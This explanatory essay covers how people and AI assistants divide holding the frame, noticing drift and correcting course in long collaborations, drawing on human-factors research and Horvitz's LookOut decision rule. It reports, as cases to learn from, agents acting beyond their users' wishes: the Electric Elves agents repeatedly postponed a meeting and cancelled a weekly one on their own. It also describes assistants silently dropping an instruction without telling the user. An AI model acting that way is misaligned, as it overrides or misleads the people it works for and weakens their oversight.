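# Who Keeps Track in Long Human–AI Collaborations: Dividing Cognitive Labor Between People and Assistants

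## Three jobs in any long collaboration

People now work with AI assistants on tasks that last much longer than one question and answer, such as writing a report, building software, or taking a course of study. The work can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks, and somebody has to remember what it is for throughout. The person or the assistant can do this, or they can share it, but it can easily happen that neither does. Psychologists and engineers have argued about how to divide such labor since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and much of their vocabulary is still useful.

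Suppose a town council employee has two weeks to write a report, with an assistant's help, on whether the town should keep a rural bus line. The report is for the councillors, has a limit of ten pages, and may use only figures the council has already published. On the third day she decides to leave out school transport because another department is handling it. By the second week the draft is sixteen pages long, includes a section on school transport, and reads like a case for closing the line. She never chose any of this. She asked for a stronger opening, then more on costs, then a comparison with neighboring towns, and each answer was a fair response to the request just before it.

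The first job is holding the frame, which means keeping the goal, the constraints and the decisions still in force available and up to date as the work goes on. The frame of the bus report included the page limit and, from the third day, the exclusion of school transport, but nobody held it, and the draft drifted. The second job is noticing drift, which is a gradual departure of the work from what the person wants, or would want on reflection, without a decision to change it. If the employee had concluded from the figures that the line should close, and said so, the new direction would not have been drift. The third job is correcting course once someone has noticed the drift, either by bringing the work back to its goal or by openly changing the goal. Different parties can do these jobs. For example, the assistant might keep the list of constraints, the employee might notice the growing page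 count, and either might propose the cuts.

### What an assistant has to work with

A turn is one message from the user and everything the assistant does in response. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text a piece at a time based on the text it receives. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account when producing its next output. It has to hold the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached and the standing instructions from the company that runs the product. The largest windows have room for several books, so the bus report would fit easily. Even when everything fits, the model may not use it well. Experiments have found that accuracy drops when a task arrives over several turns instead of all at once. When very long work outgrows the window, the software drops older passages or replaces them with a summary,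 which can easily omit the one sentence that excluded school transport.

A new session normally starts with an empty conversation. The model keeps the general knowledge it acquired in training, but not what the employee typed on the third day, unless she supplies it again or the product stores notes and loads them. Those notes contain only what someone thought worth writing down, and they become outdated if nobody revises them when a decision changes.

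An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. A plain chatbot writes a paragraph and then waits for the user's reply. An agent with access to the employee's folders could search the council's archive, rebuild the tables and rewrite four chapters before she reads anything. The work can then drift as far between two of her messages as it would over days of messages with a chatbot.

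### Dividing the work by who does it better

The oldest systematic answer to the question comes from American psychologists planning research for air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of their day and drew up what engineers still call the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
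|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
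| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group wisely warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. Language models now improvise, find patterns and reason inductively. The list's entries on memory still hold up surprisingly well. An assistant that starts every session empty does store information briefly and then erase it completely, while its user remembers, more or less, for the whole two weeks. Read literally, the list would mean that the council employee should hold the frame from one session to the next.

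The main objection to the list is that adding a machine changes the human's work instead of removing a part of it. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the field of cognitive systems engineering from the early 1980s, made this argument. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", Dekker and Woods (2002) wrote that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". Critics of the list use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave everything around it unchanged.

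The bus report is an example. When the assistant takes over the drafting, the employee takes on new work. She writes instructions, reads sixteen pages of somebody else's prose and judges claims whose sources she has not seen. If she had typed those pages herself, she would have noticed the length, and probably the school buses, without trying. Now she has to make a separate effort to pay attention to the frame.

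De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the most important regularity in automation, that engineers automate what the machine does better, and that its critics' theories give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. They also report that Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Their defense works for a self-contained task with a clear measure of success, such as adding up a table of costs. It works much less well for holding the frame, noticing drift and correcting course, because the difficulty of each depends on who did the rest of the work.

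Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, applied the same argument to AI agents, reading the AI company Anthropic's study of its own staff as a new example of the old pattern. The engineers' work had shifted toward coordinating agents, and nothing suggested that they had less of it.

### The person and the machine as one unit

Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying a person and a machine together, as one unit that has to keep a task under control, instead of comparing them. They called this unit a joint cognitive system. Their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, reviewed by Bade (2008) in *Cognitive systems*, defines a cognitive system as any system that can change its behavior based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", which loosely means keeping things in order when they would otherwise fall into disorder. Because the definition is about what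 a system does, it can be applied without deciding whether the machine thinks. In a cockpit, the unit is two pilots and the aircraft's automation. For the bus report, it is the employee, the assistant and arguably her file of notes. On this view, "the assistant lost the instruction" and "she did not repeat the instruction" describe the same failure, in which the pair lost control of the report.

The book describes control as four layers of activity that run at the same time. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, worked the layers out for airliners:

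- Targeting sets and resets the goals, such as which runway to use, or whether another airport would be better.
- Monitoring makes the plan for getting there and watches its progress, by way of the flight path, the fuel and the weather.
- Regulating turns the plan into particular tasks and values, such as a lower speed ahead, and checks the present values against the plan.
- Tracking is the moment-to-moment handling of the controls.

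Goals pass down as targets for the layers below. Observations pass up and sometimes lead the crew to revise the goals. In the bus report, tracking would mean wording sentences, and regulating would mean controlling the length and content of a section. Monitoring would mean checking whether the draft is still becoming the report the councillors need, and targeting would mean deciding which report that is.

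The three jobs map roughly onto these layers. Holding the frame keeps the results of targeting and the current plan available to the layers below. Noticing drift belongs mostly to monitoring. Correcting course happens in regulating and tracking when the work returns to its goal, and in targeting when the goal changes. This mapping is a device for comparing collaborations. Hollnagel and Woods did not propose it, and their work neither supports nor refutes it. They held that the model needs several layers, but no particular number.

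Some evidence suggests that moving between layers matters. In one of their two simulator experiments, Woltjer and colleagues gave airline crews in a simulated Boeing 747 a wind change that forced them to abandon a landing, an autopilot that stopped following the commanded heading, and a bird strike that knocked out one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts scored the crews against a list of desired actions. The researchers then took nine of the twelve crews, from the lower and higher ends of the scores, and traced what each did at every layer. Crews that moved often between layers tended to score higher. After the bird strike, a crew that alternated evaluation with action carried out four of the seven desired actions, while a crew whose pattern the researchers labeled "discussion and inaction" carried out two. Weaker crews made plans that nobody carried out, or noticed things at the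 controls that they didn't work into the plan. A comparison of nine crews from the ends of the range cannot establish a cause, and a score out of seven is coarse. Still, the council employee failed in a similar way, making a sound decision on the third day that was never applied to the sentences.

### Common ground

A person and an assistant can hand decisions to each other only if each has some idea of what the other knows. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied this in ordinary conversation, used "common ground" to mean what both parties know, and know that the other knows, about the task and its state. They build and maintain it through questions, confirmations and repairs, a process called grounding. Speakers keep grounding until both have reason to believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, so a landing clearance takes more grounding than a remark about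 the weather.

Aviation has many examples. Fitts and colleagues noted that controllers often ask pilots to confirm they have understood critical information, because it is hard to be sure a person has noticed and remembered a particular fact. Woltjer and colleagues list a crew's planning activities, which include reading the map together to establish common ground.

The evidence of understanding is poorer between a person and an assistant. The employee typed her decision about school transport and reasonably takes it as settled. A later session may never have received that decision, but its text will be just as fluent as if it had, so nothing in the prose gives her a reason to check.

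In a passage that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods argued that people adapt to one another so well in conversation because each person is a ready-made model of the other. They thought machines were unlikely to become good models of their users in the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks too strong, at least for language, since assistants easily adjust their tone and level to a reader. It holds up better for the state of the work and of the person doing it. Hochstein cites an engineer at Anthropic whose agents raised trivial and serious requests with the same urgency.

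### The ironies of automation

The employee might let the assistant do nearly everything and just keep an eye on it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined that arrangement in process plants and on flight decks, where automatic equipment did the routine control and a human operator watched, ready to take over. She first argued that engineers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the engineers could not work out how to automate, usually including watching the equipment.

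Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would look at the dials, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, and in many plants the computer was installed because human judgment was not good enough.

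Taking over is even harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the current state fades faster, or never forms. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. The employee who opens sixteen unfamiliar pages two days before her deadline is in much the same position.

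Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A fluent draft hides drift in a similar way, because each paragraph reads well even when the draft as a whole is going in the wrong direction.

Some of these points apply better than others to work with an assistant. The half-hour limit comes from watching quiet displays for rare signals, whereas an assistant's user more often has too much to read. The loss of practice and the time it takes to understand the work apply about as well to a draft or a program as to a chemical plant.

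The older literature offers two remedies. Fitts and colleagues, who had already concluded that people make poor monitors, wanted machines to monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. That suits any rule that can be stated exactly, such as a ten-page limit, but "reads like a case for closing the line" is a matter of judgment. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start, so that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it when they see a need. Observability helps a person notice drift and directability helps her correct it, but both still depend on her having the frame in mind when she looks.

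None of these ideas settles in advance who should look after the bus report, so the evidence has to come from actual collaborations. Those on record range from technicians using an expert system in 1987 to people directing many agents in 2026. The same questions apply to each. Who held the frame, who noticed drift and who corrected course? What did the work demand of them, including the person's oversight burden, the time and attention spent reading, checking, approving and redirecting an assistant's work? How often did the job go undone or go wrong?

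## Technicians and a fault-finding expert system, 1987

In the earliest of these collaborations, technicians diagnosed faults in a device with the help of an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules its builders have collected from specialists. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied this work in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*. The program requested measurements and gave instructions, which the technicians carried out.

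David Woods had already analyzed this kind of session in *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article for *AI Magazine*. He described a hypothetical "computer consultant" and left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. The user opens the session, and the machine controls which data to gather. It then offers a solution, sometimes as several candidates with a likelihood for each. The user may ask for an explanation, if the builders have provided one, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

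Designers of such systems put most of their effort into the rules and usually left the user to read the meters and carry out the repair. Woods pointed out that this made the user an interface between the machine and its surroundings. One design team proposed letting physicians enter facts that they considered important but that the program did not use. Woods cited this as an example of how far designers would go to get users to accept a machine's answers.

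In such a session, the program kept track of which faults were still possible and what to test next. It could detect a mistake in its diagnosis only if the answer to one of its questions revealed it. The technician, whose official job was to supply readings, had to notice anything else.

### How the sessions broke down

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) summarized the 1987 results by calling this form of cooperation "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". A brittle system works in the situations its designers expected but copes badly with others. The complicating factors they list include new situations, special conditions, errors in following the instructions, and bugs in the expert system itself. For example, if a technician measured at the wrong terminal and typed in the result, the program would treat the number as true and base every later question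 on it.

If technicians did any diagnosis of their own, they did it in parallel, outside their exchange with the program. Those who only gathered data therefore had no independent check on the direction of the program's diagnosis, while those who also worked on the problem might see that the program was wrong but had no good way to communicate this to it.

The summary is useful evidence of how these sessions failed, but it gives no failure rates. Woods was an author of both works.

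### Following a wrong line of diagnosis

In the same book, Woods and colleagues used a nuclear incident to show how a small change makes a familiar fault much harder to diagnose. The incident also helps show how a wrong line of reasoning could develop. Their version has no expert system, but suppose the operators were using one like the 1987 program.

In a pressurized water reactor, water from the reactor runs through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water around them. One of the tubes breaks, and reactor water leaks into that supply. Radiation detectors on that side would normally pick up the leak, but the plant lost electric power just before the break, which stopped the flow of air or water that carries radiation to the detectors.

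The program prompts the operator for the radiation reading, and the operator accurately enters the normal value shown on the display. The program then rules out a broken tube and checks other explanations for the falling pressure. It prompts for more readings, and each request makes sense given the answers so far. The operator can follow every instruction correctly and still lead the program further from the fault.

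To see the mistake, the operator has to know how radiation reaches the detectors and that the power failure interrupted it, which makes a normal reading uninformative. The operator also has to realize that the program ruled out the broken tube because of that one reading. Answering the program's questions does not teach the operator any of this.

Taking a more active part is not always enough either. Studies of nuclear operators who used paper instructions in simulated and actual accidents found that some kept following the rules when the circumstances called for something else. Others rightly saw that the standard response would not work, but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. People correct instructions better when they know what the instructions are for. Woods and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembling an electrical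 circuit made more errors when the instructions only listed steps than when they also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

### Responsible for the result, but not in control

The technician was responsible for the diagnosis, but the program controlled how it was reached. Woods and colleagues called this a double bind because, in hindsight, the technician could be blamed for rejecting advice that turned out to be right, for following advice that turned out to be wrong, or for correctly distrusting the program but then failing to solve the problem alone.

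In his 1985 article, Woods expected users either to reject everything the machine offered and find reasons to think it unreliable, or to stop using their own judgment because the consequences of wrongly overriding it were too serious. When people call in a human specialist instead, the specialist usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility. The council employee cannot hand over the bus report in that way, because her name is on it regardless of who wrote the paragraphs.

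The same bind can arise without a computer. Managers at one nuclear plant told workers to follow every written procedure word for word, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Woods and colleagues recount that the workers developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". They were judging for themselves what the job required, and did so in secret because the official arrangement gave them no way to do it openly.

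Woods also quoted a complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program does almost the whole job but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program placed the parts as it did, so has to think through the whole problem again. Bainbridge's operator is in the same position, having to take over a process without knowing its state.

### Offering a solution or helping to find one

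Woods concluded that designers should use computers to help people reach a decision, not to produce solutions for people to accept or reject. His main reason was that filtering somebody else's solutions is hard, and in 1985 researchers knew very little about how well people did it. A user might notice that an answer looked odd for that type of problem, or remember that the machine often failed in such cases. A more thorough user could solve the problem separately and compare the results, but this means doing the job twice and takes skill that the user may lose by leaving the work to the machine.

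Explanations gave limited help and were often just a trace of the rules that had led to the answer. Woods had met commercial developers who worried about providing even that, because competitors might learn enough from a series of traces to build a similar product. Others feared that a user who learned to diagnose well from good explanations might leave and compete with the company.

Woods drew on mathematical models that treat the machine and the person as two decision makers in a row. The machine raises an alarm, and the person decides whether to believe it. Two properties of the machine matter: its sensitivity, or how well it separates real faults from healthy readings, and its criterion, or how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm.

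An invented example shows why both matter. One reading in a hundred comes from a real fault. A monitor that catches 90 percent of faults and gives false alarms on 1 percent of healthy readings will be right in about 48 percent of its alarms. With a lower criterion, the monitor catches 99 percent of faults but gives false alarms on 10 percent of healthy readings. Its sensitivity is unchanged in the standard model, but only about 9 percent of its alarms are now right, so a busy person will soon stop checking them.

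In the models, the pair can do better or worse than the machine alone, depending on the machine's criterion and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. The results also suggested treating the machine's output as evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. An assistant that warned the council employee about possible drift in every second paragraph would catch the school buses, but she might have stopped reading the warnings by then.

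Woods based his picture of good advice on studies by Alty and Coombs of university staff who advised computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the advisor kept firm control, asking for particular facts and then giving a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often only the immediate one, not the underlying difficulty. In the better sessions, an experienced user with a job to do and a specialist in the local computer system shared control while they worked out what the problem was. These were conversations between people, so they support Woods's argument about machines only by analogy. Still, the bus report went wrong in much the same way as the unsatisfactory sessions, with immediate problems handled one at a time.

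In Woods's view, a good advisor can answer questions about what an action would do, what side effects it would have and what has to be in place first. He pointed to programs that criticized the user's own plan. The user stays in charge and frames the problem, while the machine helps the user notice missing prerequisites or likely consequences.

This argument depends on the person having something to contribute. Woods thought designers were almost always wrong to assume an incompetent user, because the person and the machine each had part of the relevant expertise. That was a reasonable view of expert systems in 1985, but today it needs checking for each kind of work, since a current model will often find the fault in a computer program faster than the person who reported it. If people's overrides make the results worse, asking them to filter solutions is a poor use of their time. They are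 more likely to know better than the model what they want the program to do and what has happened that nobody wrote down.

### What working together requires

Woods and others spent the following years studying how machines could work better with people. In 1991 Malin, Schreckenghost and Woods evaluated fault-management systems at NASA and recommended ways to design them. In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context* (1994), Woods complained that automation was often "strong, silent and non-directable". It could carry out long sequences of tasks, but the people in charge kept asking what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. When something odd happened, they first checked whether another person or machine had caused it. Studies in aviation and medicine had found that poor feedback from the automation contributed to these surprises.

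Ten years later, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, including Woods, gave a general account in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). They extended Herbert Clark's work on conversation to other kinds of coordination, such as relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They counted something as joint activity only if the parties intended to work together and each party's actions depended on the other's. By this definition, two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel rather than jointly.

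Joint activity begins with what they called a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and do what coordination requires. In their example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she otherwise would and avoid complicated shortcuts. Either driver who decides to leave the convoy has to tell the other. Otherwise Alice may circle back to look for Bob when he has already gone home.

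An assistant breaks this last rule when it loses an old instruction and stops following it without telling the user. Under the compact, it would have to say that the instruction was no longer available, or at least give the user a way to find out.

The group then set out three requirements for coordinating well. The first is mutual predictability, which means that each party must be able to estimate what the other will do, how long it will take and how hard it will be. Shared routines help because they let each party learn something from the other's inaction. If the assistant always warns about the page limit, the employee can infer from the absence of a warning that the draft still fits, but she has to count the pages herself if it warns only sometimes.

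The second is common ground, which Klein and colleagues divided into what the parties knew at the start, what has happened so far and the current state of the work. In their example, a senior anesthesiologist returned to an operation, looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was fast. The junior anesthesiologist replied that this was better than slow. The heart rate had dropped earlier, and the treatment for that had pushed it too high. The monitors showed the current state accurately, but the senior doctor needed the history to understand it. An assistant that opens the draft of the bus report in a new session also lacks the history.

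Third, the parties must be able to redirect each other. Each has to let the other's actions change its own, and sometimes give up a short-term goal for a larger one. The 1987 program could direct the technician, who had few ways to direct it in return.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich also wrote a well-known paper on "ten challenges" for making automation a team player. Hochstein picks out two of them for today's agents. The first is that the machine needs a model of what its human teammates believe and how they behave. The second is that it must be able to observe what they do and infer their current state and intentions. Both matter for noticing drift. If the employee deletes the section on school transport twice, an assistant that meets the second challenge should infer that she wants it left out and ask before writing it a third time. The first challenge matters more for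 holding the frame, because she may believe the assistant still remembers a decision that it has lost.

Klein and colleagues developed their requirements by comparing examples from different fields. Their list is therefore a good guide to what to look for in a collaboration, but it does not show how much each requirement improves the result.

### How much of this applies to language models

A language model is much easier to redirect than the 1987 program. If the reactor operator typed that the detectors had lost their supply of air and water, a current model would probably reconsider the diagnosis of a broken tube. It might well ask about the power supply first, because its training covers a lot of general engineering. It can also answer the questions about side effects and preconditions that Woods wanted a good advisor to answer. Users are therefore much less restricted to either accepting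 a solution or overriding it.

Explanations have less clearly improved. A rule trace was tedious to read, but it recorded the rules the program had applied. A language model's explanation is more text from the same process that produced the answer, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. It can still be useful because the user can check its reasons against the facts. But a user who takes a clear explanation as proof that the answer is sound will be worse at catching wrong answers than one who had no explanation.

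Brittleness has also changed form. Woods and colleagues observed that human listeners routinely fill gaps in what others say by working out what the speaker is trying to achieve. Expert systems of the 1980s could hardly do this. Language models do it all the time, so they tolerate vague instructions and unexpected situations far better. But when a model fills a gap with a wrong guess, the work continues smoothly and the user may never learn that there was a gap. Machines that fail outside their limits were still a problem in 2017, when *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues), a conference panel that included Emilie Roth, discussed how such technologies affect the people who work with them.

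The 1987 study therefore applies best where a person and a system divide the work in the same way, whatever the software. Somebody who asks a chatbot why the boiler has stopped, then reads out pressures and presses the buttons it suggests, has the same role as the technicians in the study. The chatbot depends on those readings, and the person may not know which of them matter. The person can easily correct the chatbot in plain language, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

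Agents change the arrangement more, because they can often gather their own data. An agent that runs the tests and reads the files saves the user dull work and some typing errors, but the user also loses a chance to notice things. The technicians of 1987 at least saw the measurements as they typed them in, whereas the council employee whose agent searches the archive may not see the figures until they appear in the draft.

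## LookOut: a rule for when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent, 1999

The 1987 program led the exchange from the first question to the last. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the person or the machine may act, ask or take the lead, depending on the situation. The term goes back to SCHOLAR, a teaching program that Carbonell (1970) described in *AI in CAI*. The student and the computer could each ask questions and answer the other's.

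By the late 1990s, interface researchers were publicly debating whether users or software should take the initiative. Some wanted software agents that would watch what users did and act for them, while others preferred better tools for direct manipulation, such as menus and icons that users operate themselves. Marti Hearst, who introduced the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested that the person and the computer should each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time, which is close to the Fitts list with timing added.

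In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent. He had already helped to build programs that used people's actions and queries to infer what they needed from the software. One of these, which Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described in *The Lumière Project* (1998), was the basis for the animated Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97. The 1999 paper's example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the e-mail and calendar program Outlook.

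### From an e-mail to a probability

When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 e-mails, half of them relevant to scheduling. To keep the classifier learning during use, LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

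If LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It worked out relative dates from the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's e-mail meant today. When it could not find a particular time, it showed the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

LookOut only had to judge, from one message, whether to step in. The user kept track of the little context there was and corrected the result.

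### Acting or doing nothing

LookOut made that judgment by comparing expected utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, here between 0 and 1. There are four outcomes, because the user either has the goal or does not, and the system either acts or does not. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

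EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(no act) = p × u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(no act, no goal)

At the threshold p*, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

p* × [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)] = (1 − p*) × [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of helping someone who wants help. The bracket on the right is the harm of intruding on someone who does not. Solving for p* gives:

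p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]}

The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The system should act when p is above it.

In an invented example, leaving an uninterested user alone has a utility of 0.9, and opening an unwanted calendar over their work has a utility of 0. Making a wanted appointment has a utility of 1, and failing to offer one has a utility of 0.4, since the user can still make it by hand. The harm is 0.9 and the benefit 0.6, so p* is 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. If the user can remove the unwanted calendar with a single keystroke, the utility of opening it rises to 0.6. The harm then falls to 0.3 and p* to about 0.33, so an easy undo justifies acting on much weaker evidence.

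The utilities also change with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to take a wanted action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold.

### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. Asking usually does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want one, but is usually less useful than acting if the user does. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants an appointment is in the middle range. LookOut then has two thresholds, doing nothing below the lower one, asking between them, and acting above the higher one.

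To continue the invented example, give asking a utility of 0.85 when the user has the goal and 0.7 when the user does not. The best choices are then:

| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No easy undo | p below 0.31 | p from 0.31 to 0.82 | p above 0.82 |
| Easy undo | p below 0.31 | p from 0.31 to 0.40 | p above 0.40 |

When an action is easy to undo, the assistant has little need to ask first. An assistant that requests permission before every command asks regardless of the value of p.

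LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them with their own, or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold implicitly assumes some set of utilities.

### Timing and graceful failure

Even a correct offer of help can come too early, while the user is still reading. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service. This time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, leveling off for long messages. LookOut used the curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also fit a curve to its own user's habits or wait a fixed time set by the user.

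Horvitz presented LookOut as an illustration of twelve principles. Four of them roughly restate the decision rule: automation should be genuinely useful, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh costs against benefits, and use dialogue to settle the uncertainties that matter. Another principle is that designers should model what the user is attending to and consider delaying a service until it will distract less.

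Four more principles concern handling failure well. Users should be able to start or stop a service directly. Wrong guesses should do little harm. When a system is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly, as LookOut did when it showed a whole week instead of guessing a time. Users should also be able to complete or refine whatever the system produces. If a busy user ignored LookOut's question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The character waited longer before disappearing if p was high or if the microphone picked up a "hmmm".

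The remaining principles call for socially appropriate behavior, continued learning, and a working memory of recent interactions, so users can refer naturally to something they and the system have just dealt with. The last comes closest to holding the frame but covers only short-term memory. The council employee's decision to leave out school transport was more than a week old when it mattered, and she had no reason to mention it again.

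### Grounding in 2007

When Horvitz returned to the subject in 2007, he focused on grounding, which for him covered the situation, the goal, and who would contribute what and when. The 1999 rule had dealt with only one part of this, uncertainty about whether the user had a particular goal. Horvitz also wanted computers to recognize problems the user was not attending to, divide them into parts, identify the parts a machine could do well, and combine the results with the user's work. They would also have to track how well they and the user understood each other.

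He suggested that a computer could display its estimate of that understanding as a colored glow, green when things were going well, yellow when there was some confusion and red when the joint work was probably failing. He also imagined a system that would listen to pilots and air traffic controllers and raise an alarm if they misunderstood each other. His example was the 1977 collision at Tenerife, in which 583 people died.

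These were proposals, and Horvitz described the field as still in its infancy. The colored glow would be very useful for work like the bus report, but it would need a record of what the person and the assistant had agreed. An assistant that has lost the decision about school transport can't check the draft against it, so the glow might stay green until the deadline even if the draft contradicts it.

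### What the rule takes as given

LookOut's rule needs a value for p, and in long work that value depends on what information the assistant still has. Suppose the employee asks for the report to "cover everyone who would lose their bus". An assistant with only that message might reasonably put the probability that she wants a section on school transport at 0.9, and write one. If it also had her decision from the third day, it might put the probability at 0.5, because she could have changed her mind. It should then ask, according to the first row of the table. The rule and the utilities are the same in both cases, so a better decision rule would not make up for information missing from the frame.

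The argument for an easy undo has a similar weakness, since the user can undo only what she notices. If she notices half of the wrong actions and the other half do their full harm, the average utility of a wrong action in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the threshold between asking and acting rises from 0.40 to about 0.73.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes later corrections into account. In one experiment, a simulated user with a particular meaning in mind asked ambiguous questions. When this user could correct a wrong answer, the system asked fewer clarifying questions, and the total of clarifying questions and corrections also fell. Asking less is sensible for a short answer that the user reads at once, but riskier for a sixteen-page document in which each paragraph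 looks fine.

The rule also assumes that the utilities are known. One way to get them is to measure something concrete, such as time. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposed that a programming assistant should display a piece of code only if checking and editing it would take the programmer less time than writing it. However, measuring the time saved on one suggestion does not show whether the program is still the one the programmer wanted.

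*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant, Gumbo, that reads the user's screenshots and builds a list of statements about the user, such as that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago. From these, a language model estimates how likely a suggestion is to be useful, how much good it would do, and how much harm it would do to wrongly show or withhold it. Gumbo then applies the 1999 comparison to these estimates. Utilities no longer have to be collected from each user in advance, but they are now guesses, like the probabilities.

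A third approach is to value a question by what its answer would change. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues compared the best expected utility available now with the average of the best utilities available after each possible answer. The difference is the value of the information, and the assistant asks when that value exceeds the utility lost by asking. In the invented example without an undo, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.6 when p is 0.6. A truthful answer would let the system choose correctly every time, for an average of 0.96, so the question is worth 0.36. With the easy undo, acting at once is already worth 0.84, so the question is worth only 0.12.

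Dong and colleagues tried this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the utility values themselves, giving a correct diagnosis ten times the utility of a correctly guessed animal, and nobody has such a figure for keeping a council report neutral.

### Many decisions in a row

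LookOut could treat each e-mail separately because a mistake about one appointment rarely affected the next. An agent writing a report makes a long series of choices that build on each other. Suppose it makes 50, each with a 97 percent chance of being what the user wants. Each choice is well above the threshold for acting, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 22 percent. A wrong choice may also look right on its own. An extra half page improves almost any section of the bus report, but twelve extra half pages put the report over its page limit.

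Something like this happened in the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, where software agents rescheduled meetings and handled other chores for a research group. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe reported that one agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It correctly applied a rule learned from its user's choices, but the rule didn't include the growing nuisance to everyone else. Another agent wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered within five minutes, which left the agent to decide alone.

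These early agents used learned rules rather than expected utilities, so their failures do not directly test Horvitz's method. But Scerri and colleagues saw a weakness in earlier approaches, including one by Horvitz. These approaches chose only once whether to hand a decision to the user or keep it. Scerri and colleagues had their agents plan a sequence of steps instead. For example, an agent might ask the user, wait a limited time, postpone the meeting once for long enough to get an answer, and decide alone only if none came. The agents chose among sequences with a Markov decision process, a method that values each action partly by the situations it is likely to lead to. Over months of use, the agents made thousands of decisions this way, which the researchers judged consistently sensible.

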